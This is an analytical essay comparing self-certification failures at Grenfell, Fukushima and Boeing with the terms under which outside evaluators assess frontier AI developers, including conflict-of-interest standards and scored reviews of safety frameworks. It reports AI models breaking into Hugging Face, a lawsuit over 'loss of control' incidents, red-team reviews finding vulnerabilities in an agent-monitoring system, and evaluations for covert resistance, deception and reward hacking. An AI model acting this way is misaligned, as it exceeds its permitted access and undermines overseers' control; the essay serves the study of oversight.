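In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The insulation behind the panels was also combustible. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. Much of it concerns how such products came to have reassuring test reports and certificates.

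Manufacturers chose and paid the organisations that assessed their products, so these organisations depended on them for business. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, ran fire tests. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued certificates that architects and building inspectors trusted.

Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2004 and 2005 showing that they burned far more dangerously when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It kept these results from the BBA, which certified the product in 2008. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, but that such strategies worked largely because the BBA was incompetent, neglected its own checks and was too willing to accommodate its customers.

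The insulation maker Celotex obtained a misleading report from a real test. Its product failed a large-scale fire test at the BRE in early 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points on the test wall, which then passed. The BRE's report didn't mention the boards, so a reader would have credited the insulation with the result. The inquiry criticised the BRE's testing of external walls over many years as unprofessional and lacking in rigour, and saw signs that the BRE had put keeping customers ahead of public safety.

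Local building inspectors relied on these documents and so had poor evidence. The central government had better evidence from 2001, when the BRE tested panels with the same kind of core for it and they burned violently. The department responsible for building rules kept the result confidential and didn't tighten its guidance, though officials had reason to think the guidance was dangerous. This isn't forbearance in the strict sense, since the officials weren't overlooking a violation.

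The BBA said in its defence that manufacturers had deceived it. The inquiry agreed that they had but didn't accept this as an excuse, because a certifier's purpose is to check manufacturers' claims.

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator take over certification, that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history, and that certificates include all the supporting test results. Full disclosure would have exposed both Arconic's hidden tests and Celotex's first failure, even if the manufacturers had still chosen their own testers. In February 2025 the government accepted most of the recommendations in full, but it refused to let the new regulator issue certificates, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that had certified a product would be embarrassed to find it dangerous later.

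### The ministry that promoted nuclear power

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose policy was to expand nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to the reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and academic, which reported in July 2012.

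The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave the company no specific instructions. In 2006 the government also introduced stricter earthquake guidelines for existing plants. TEPCO had not finished the necessary reinforcement of the three reactors when the earthquake came five years later, and the commission concluded that the agency had tacitly consented to the delay.

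TEPCO did keep some evidence to itself. The site stood about 10 metres above the sea, and in 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO did not give the agency this figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster. An earlier report might have helped, but the agency had failed to act on a similar warning for years. Better measurement would have helped less here than in the other three cases.

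The commission also described how, in the 1990s, another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told the power companies they needn't plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. An industry's expertise is usually a reason to let it assess itself, but here it worked against the regulators, who depended on the companies' experts for technical knowledge and couldn't tell when they were wrong.

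TEPCO's main defence was that nobody could have foreseen such a large tsunami. The commission rejected this and called the disaster man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. TEPCO had mainly worried that new safety rules would interrupt the running of its reactors and lead to lawsuits.

In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excused individuals too easily. If culture were the main cause, moving the regulator out of the ministry should have changed little. Japan moved it in September 2012 by creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority. In November 2024 the new body refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant. The refusal suggests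 that the institution mattered, though one refusal in twelve years isn't strong evidence, and the disaster would have made any regulator stricter.

England may be about to create a milder version of the old Japanese problem. The government plans to merge its water regulators into a single body. According to the statement in the UK Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025), this body will help attract billions of pounds of investment and "balance different priorities" as well as reduce pollution. A regulator responsible for both attracting investment and reducing pollution may hesitate to punish a company whose investors it is trying to reassure.

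### What disasters can't show

Governments do not hold public inquiries into aircraft that fly safely for thirty years. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to figures cited by the House committee. So if an aircraft crashes, its maker's employees will almost certainly have approved most of its certification work, whether or not delegating that work to manufacturers makes aircraft less safe.

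Suppose company staff certify 940 of every 1,000 parts and the regulator certifies the other 60, and that 1% of the parts in each group are dangerous. For every 1,000 parts, investigators would trace about nine dangerous ones to company staff and fewer than one to the regulator. Both arrangements fail at the same rate in this example, but self-certification would appear to cause nearly all the danger. Judging whether self-certification makes a difference requires the failure rate under each arrangement, which the four inquiries don't report.

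Defenders of delegation also have a misleading figure. In May 2019 the head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, told foreign regulators that American airlines had carried 7 billion passengers on 90 million flights in ten years with one death. This figure excludes the 346 people killed in the two MAX crashes because they were flying on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. The safety record also reflects good pilots, good maintenance and many older aircraft that the FAA had certified when it still appointed the representatives itself.

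Hindsight distorts the evidence too. Investigators who know why an aircraft crashed can search 600,000 pages for an engineer who worried about that cause, but they don't count the many worries on a large engineering project that come to nothing. If 1,500 representatives had passed on every doubt, the FAA's 24 engineers might still have missed the important one. An international panel that reviewed the MAX thought FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known all the details of MCAS. This is plausible, but the panel made that judgment already knowing that MCAS was dangerous.

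The inquiries are much better evidence of how a failure happened than of how common such failures are. They can establish who had the evidence and when, which helps distinguish weak oversight from forbearance, where a regulator knows of a problem and does not act. Boeing's representatives kept a test result from an agency that might have acted on it, whereas the Japanese agency had its warning five years before the tsunami. A statistical study that recorded only outcomes would have counted both as failures of safety regulation.

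Measuring how often self-certification fails would require checking products that haven't failed. An aviation authority could have its own engineers repeat the work behind a random sample of the approvals that company staff give on each new design, without telling the company in advance which approvals it will check. The error rate would cover safe aircraft as well as those that crash.

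## How outside evaluators are chosen, admitted and paid

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a developer typically does this because it has agreed to a test, or has commissioned and paid for one. Either way, they argue, the developer largely controls what the evaluator examines, who does the work, who pays and what the public can read.

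*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that testing a model remotely, as most outside evaluators have done, misses risks inside the company, where AI agents now do some of the research. It dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. This was a one-off pilot, unlike the partnership Anthropic later announced with Accenture.

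In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The researchers could not query the model involved. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident.

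OpenAI decided, visit by visit, how much time these researchers had. An evaluator that needs another invitation to finish its work has a reason not to annoy the company that grants it. Nothing suggests that these researchers held back, and they were frank about the limits of their work.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He argued that outsiders need to verify whether developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

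Later that month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, since a company could meet it by hiring one auditor for a narrow job.

Evaluators tried to define the stronger promise before companies could water it down. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organizations, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. On September 18 it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions:

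- *Independence.* No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- *Variety.* Each developer admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- *Openness.* Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only through a process with a time limit.
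- *Protection.* Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- *Access.* Evaluators get what the developer's own highly privileged employees get, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The heads of several evaluation organizations also signed. They would benefit if developers had to admit more evaluators, but they also know best how developers hinder their work.

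### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the program supported its White House commitments. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

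*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each team member, which lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the work, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

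Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI reads the report first and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face breach that led to the program. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears complaints from Transluce. The committee can act on a bad finding about an internal model, but the public won't learn of the finding.

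Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, so it had good reason to describe the terms more favorably. That makes its statement stronger evidence than the same complaint from a critic.

The other three agreements, with Apollo, METR and Goodfire, have different terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developer. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or trade secrets. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than the broad survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed.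 Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than inspection, though it will publish some findings.

thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, although Amodei had said this was the purpose of embedded evaluators. A developer that picks the questions can avoid the one it least wants to answer, even if the testers it admits are excellent and honest.

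OpenAI has a reasonable defense. In a statement to NPR, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories apply their own methods. No law required OpenAI to admit anyone in November, and these assessors will see material that outsiders have rarely seen. The terms OpenAI offers in 2027 should make it clearer whether the narrow scope was a first step or a retreat.

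### Talking to employees, and three dismissals

Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, though they can ask OpenAI to add people. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

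Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from employees who are mistaken or speculating about someone else's project, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

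The Boeing inquiry shows what evaluators could miss under such rules. At least four Boeing representatives knew of the slow reaction to MCAS in the simulator, and apparently none told the FAA. An outsider who talked to engineers at random might have heard about it, but one who could talk only to people Boeing had chosen would have had that chance only if Boeing had included someone who knew.

OpenAI employees also had a recent reason for caution. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026),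 OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three wrote that they had acted within their duties. They feared that the way the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

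The two accounts are partly compatible. A person whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he shouldn't, or use the wrong channel. Outsiders can't judge whether Korbak did without seeing the messages and the policy. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who don't know exactly what Korbak was fired for may decide it's safest to tell evaluators less. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who help them.

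Balesni later described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, weeks after Altman had publicly promised them far more. When Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Balesni and Korbak are in a dispute with their former employer, so their claims about its motives deserve less weight. Their description of the access is more credible because Transluce gives much the same one.

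### What the public gets to read

During the summer, METR and Redwood also reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary that included several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers could not know whether something important was missing.

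METR had better terms for a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, then lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

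Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about.

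This is a serious argument, because a report meant to warn about fast progress shouldn't explain how to achieve it. It also applies most strongly to the most alarming findings. If a new method had doubled the speed of research, that would be the most important finding to tell the public, but also the most valuable one to hide from rivals. Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company, however. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds.

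The terms of four assessments can be compared directly.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models covertly resist control | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Time | July 21 to August 11 | About 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
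| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Interviews with employees | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| What evaluators may publish | A broad summary | A report | Two reports | A report, without results on internal-only models |
| Can the developer redact it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can evaluators say if redactions mattered? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's summer pilot lacked the right in the last row, but both of its later agreements in the table include it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports an unfavorable finding, and removing it will make the finding look weaker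 than it is.

### The evaluators' own standard

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an evaluation have to trust the evaluators who did. The Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, was published in December 2025. It bars a developer from controlling the organization or finances of an evaluator testing its models, and has evaluators fill in a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

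In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a post from December 3, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through the standard clause by clause and argues that it lets through evaluators most people would not consider independent. One question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

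One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was discussing a job at Anthropic at the time. METR's checklist accurately recorded no simultaneous employment, but the standard's question did not cover job talks. METR revealed the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though, and a reader might reasonably want someone else to do the assessment.

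AEF-1 is also weak on family ties. It mentions shares that a spouse or dependent holds directly, but no specific question on the checklist would reveal Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case, in which an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, a co-founder of the company he then evaluates. The standard also doesn't require evaluators to find out whether their donors have stakes in AI companies.

In an earlier post about donors, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman suggests that people would have less trust, as they would if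 investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they affect findings. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a favorable report on Anthropic, but perhaps also from a critical one on OpenAI. Many of these charities fund AI safety because they consider the technology extremely dangerous, which could bias evaluators toward overstating the danger. Kedia and colleagues could show that Moody's favored its shareholders' companies because they had more than 900 related bonds to compare, but nobody has a similar number of AI assessments.

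A four-year ban on past employment would also exclude much of the field, because few people know how to search a training run for deception and many of them learned it at a frontier developer. Asking about the past four years would take almost no effort, so it's hard to see why the checklist doesn't include the question.

Bak-Coleman's most important criticism is that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hopes of future access, the V in the earlier inequality. Disclosure can't remove these hopes, because every evaluator of unreleased models has them.

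People involved with the Forum answered his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticized in his second. Their reply shows that the evaluators have detailed rules but doesn't address the gaps in them. The Forum's September letter comes closer to an answer. Its signatories ruled out other significant business with developers, asked for funding that would continue despite a dispute, and described AEF-1 as an early example that needed far more work.

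### Owners, investors and customers

AEF-1 bans the developer under test from financially controlling its evaluator, but does not ban the developer's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic while Anthropic controlled an evaluator of OpenAI. The evaluators would have to disclose any shares their owners held, but this ban would not disqualify them.

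Scale AI, in which Meta has a 49% stake, is close to a real example. When Scale tests a Meta model, AEF-1's control clause applies only if that stake amounts to control. When it tests an OpenAI model, the clause doesn't apply, even though Meta would benefit if OpenAI did badly. The Forum's letter is stricter because it rules out ownership by any frontier developer. However, that rule covers only embedded evaluators, and the signatories did not specify whether a 49% stake counts as ownership.

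Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, bought a stake in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now work inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has that stake or any control over Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire turned it down.

An evaluator that hopes the developer will buy it for billions has far more to lose from a harsh report than one that hopes for another contract. Goodfire's refusal to sell to OpenAI is some evidence that its owners value their independence, though owners also refuse offers because they expect better ones. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's later work would have been a self-run evaluation.

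Kalkar and colleagues describe Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice. A large consulting firm has staff, security procedures and auditing experience that small nonprofits often lack. But under the Forum's first condition, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much it earns from advising clients on Anthropic's products or from other work with the company.

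Nonprofit evaluators have a weaker version of the same problem. METR is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it uses free access from developers for research and engineering as well as testing. A developer can also fund a benchmark instead of paying an evaluator, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

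### Why developers keep control

Developers have good reasons to restrict access, some of which also serve the public interest. A model or a method of attack could leak. Companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters reporting that CNA cites. This fear is realistic because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people.

A good evaluator also takes up the time of the engineers it interviews, who may be the ones who would fix the problems it finds. There are too few good evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe both the workforce and the science of evaluation as young. A developer that had to admit anyone might waste weeks on a team that couldn't draw out what its models can do.

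Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may worry about what an embedded evaluator will find. California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its assessors, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. Anything an assessor wrote about such incidents could become evidence in court. This fear is understandable but a poor justification for secrecy, because evaluators are there partly to find improper conduct.

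The legitimate concerns support background checks, supervised devices, limits on what evaluators can take home, and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures of this kind. The concerns also support narrow redactions. They don't justify letting the developer choose which employees an assessor may interview, since a vetted assessor on a supervised device is no more likely to leak what she hears from an engineer the developer didn't choose than from one it did. They also don't justify letting the developer choose the evaluator, since someone else could choose from a list of organizations that had all passed the same security checks.

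Charnock and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to give an evaluator whatever it asked for unless it stated a specific reason to refuse. They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous access would reduce the developer's power to decide whether an evaluator is invited back, because the evaluator wouldn't need a new invitation for each model. The developer could still end the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly and explain why.

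### Funds, insurers and more evaluators

Publishing the terms of evaluators' work is the easiest reform, and evaluators have already won much of it. Published terms help readers give less weight to a report based on little access, and an evaluator negotiating with one developer can cite what another has granted. But they don't reduce what an evaluator could lose by being harsh, and a reader who learns that OpenAI refused a request still doesn't know what the evaluator would have found.

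Admitting several evaluators helps only if they measure the same thing. In the earlier example of the polluting plant, three honest testers caught the violation only about 60% of the time when the plant submitted just the lowest reading. If the plant had to submit all three readings and a regulator used the average, the chance of catching it would rise to 96%, because random errors partly cancel out. OpenAI gave its four assessors different jobs, which covers more risks but means that no assessor will check another's results by repeating the measurement.

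Evaluators on the same job could also disagree in public, as the Forum recommends. A developer that dismissed the harsher evaluator would then attract attention, and the others could ask for the same access that the dismissed evaluator had.

Developers could pay evaluators through a pooled fund, so that no single developer pays its own tester directly. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier developers would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and if contributions are voluntary, the fund's managers might avoid evaluators who upset several contributors at once, for fear of losing their money.

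Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate without burdening taxpayers. Their proposal covers how a fund would collect money, select qualified organizations and pay them. Several of the authors work for evaluation groups, which such a fund might one day support, but the idea follows the same logic as the Gujarat trial. A compulsory fund would be more stable than a voluntary one because a developer that disliked a report couldn't stop contributing.

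Even a compulsory fund may not be enough to keep evaluators honest, because access is often worth more to them than fees. The hired assessor from the second section expected to lose 60 by shading a report and 100 by telling the truth. Suppose that 30 of the 100 comes from fees and 70 from access to future models. A fund that pays evaluators regardless of their findings removes the 30, but 70 is still more than 60, so the assessor still shades its report. If the fund also assigns evaluators and developers have to admit them, the assessor loses nothing by telling the truth. If the fund instead pays for backchecks, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from shading doubles to 120, and the assessor does better by telling the truth even while developers control access.

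METR and Transluce already refuse fees, so a fund that did nothing except pay evaluators would change little about their relations with developers. But it could make them less dependent on donors, which would answer one of Bak-Coleman's criticisms, and it could pay for longer tests and larger teams.

AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance in place of licensed verifiers that developers select and pay. If developers couldn't release a model without insurance, they would have a reason to give outsiders access, because an insurer could demand it before quoting a price and charge more if they refused.

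Insurers would still need people who can test models, and would probably hire them from the same small field. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. That experience would help an insurer judge risk, but insurance wouldn't create a group of evaluators with no ties to the existing one.

Insurance would also do little to make evaluation results public. An insurer uses what it learns to set its premiums, and it has a commercial reason to keep that information from competitors. Unless the law required the insurer to publish its assessments, the public might learn only that the developer was insured.

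## What scored reviews of developers' own safety reports find

Few outsiders have internal access to a frontier developer, so most people who want to judge its testing must rely on its safety framework, system cards and other publications. Several research groups now grade these disclosures.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one, a promise linked to a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not yet published a framework. The study, by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risks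 and governs itself. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median across the twelve companies was 18%. The researchers deliberately set an aspirational standard, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the standard explains only part of the low scores.

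Meta scored 41% on the item for risk modelling, which means working out how an AI ability could lead to actual harm. This was the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta earned marks because its framework commits to using "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes" and describes some of these scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a well-protected corporate network with no human help. It lost marks because, like every other company, it didn't estimate how likely or severe each scenario was, and didn't commit to updating the scenarios with what its testers discover.

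The wording of a promise also affects its score, since "we may consider" gets less credit than "we will". This is one reason Google DeepMind (20%) finished just behind Meta (21%).

Companies scored especially badly on checks by people who don't answer to the product's managers. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit. Companies earn marks for promising to hire outside auditors, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn these marks and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Readers can therefore learn little from the scores about most of the ways a developer can control an outside tester.

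### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public sources and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, then weighed the indicators as they saw fit and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades.

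Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of a C+, although the institute calls it a C+ in its text. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The reviewers also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety tests. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay the outsiders who test their models, and the reviewers thought this limited the testers' independence. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much the model being graded helps people do harm.

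### What developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders report about issues such as bias, privacy, pollution and the treatment of workers who label data. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. On each of seven topics, they gave a report 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

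Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside studies scored 2.64, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so nearly all of those studies had something to report on it. They included a developer's report even if it never mentioned the topic. They also graded the amount of detail rather than the quality of the tests, and they left out tests for dangerous capabilities by groups such as METR because those covered other subjects.

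Changes over time are more informative, because they compare each developer with its own past reporting. Meta once described its bias tests in detail, but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though companies had shown they could report it. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from developers. One said companies leave out environmental results because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

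*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader annual review, checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was about 41. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

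The average had been 58 a year earlier, but companies didn't necessarily become that much more secretive, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

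Wan and colleagues reviewed five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The table shows the results of the four reviews for seven companies. In the transparency index, the middle group averaged 36 and the bottom group 15. A dash means the researchers left the company out of their main comparison.

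| Company | Safety framework (%) | Safety index (0–4.3) | Transparency (0–100) | Social impact reporting (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 2.66 | Middle group | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2.28 | Middle group | 0.74 |
| Google | 20 | 2.01 | Middle group | 1.30 |
| Meta | 21 | 1.32 | Middle group | 1.18 |
| xAI | 16 | 0.65 | 14 | – |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | Middle group | 0.77 |
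| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | Bottom group | 0.32 |

The rankings depend heavily on what the graders looked for. Anthropic led on safety frameworks but reported less about social impact than Google, Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek, so a good grade in one review is weak evidence of good reporting in general. Mistral, however, did badly in every review that graded it.

### Who moves the pass mark

Companies scored poorly on how they set their danger thresholds. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds use terms like "severe" or "acceptable" that can't be measured. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the whole industry.

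Developers can also revise their thresholds. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu recorded whether the company strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, and whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

For example, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version kept only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. This counts as a weakening because a firm promise became an option, and the change was silent because OpenAI didn't include it among the twelve changes it listed when it published the new version.

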